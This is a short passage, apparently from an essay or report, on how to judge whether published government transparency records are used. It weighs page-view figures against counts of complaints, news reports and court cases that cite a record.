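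Page views for each record would be better evidence. The Government Digital Service could publish them beside the records, but its progress page gives no such figures. Low traffic wouldn't prove that a record was useless, though. If the participants were right about who reads the detail, one visit from a reporter or a welfare adviser could matter more than a thousand from curious members of the public. Counting the complaints, news reports and court cases that cite a record would therefore also help.
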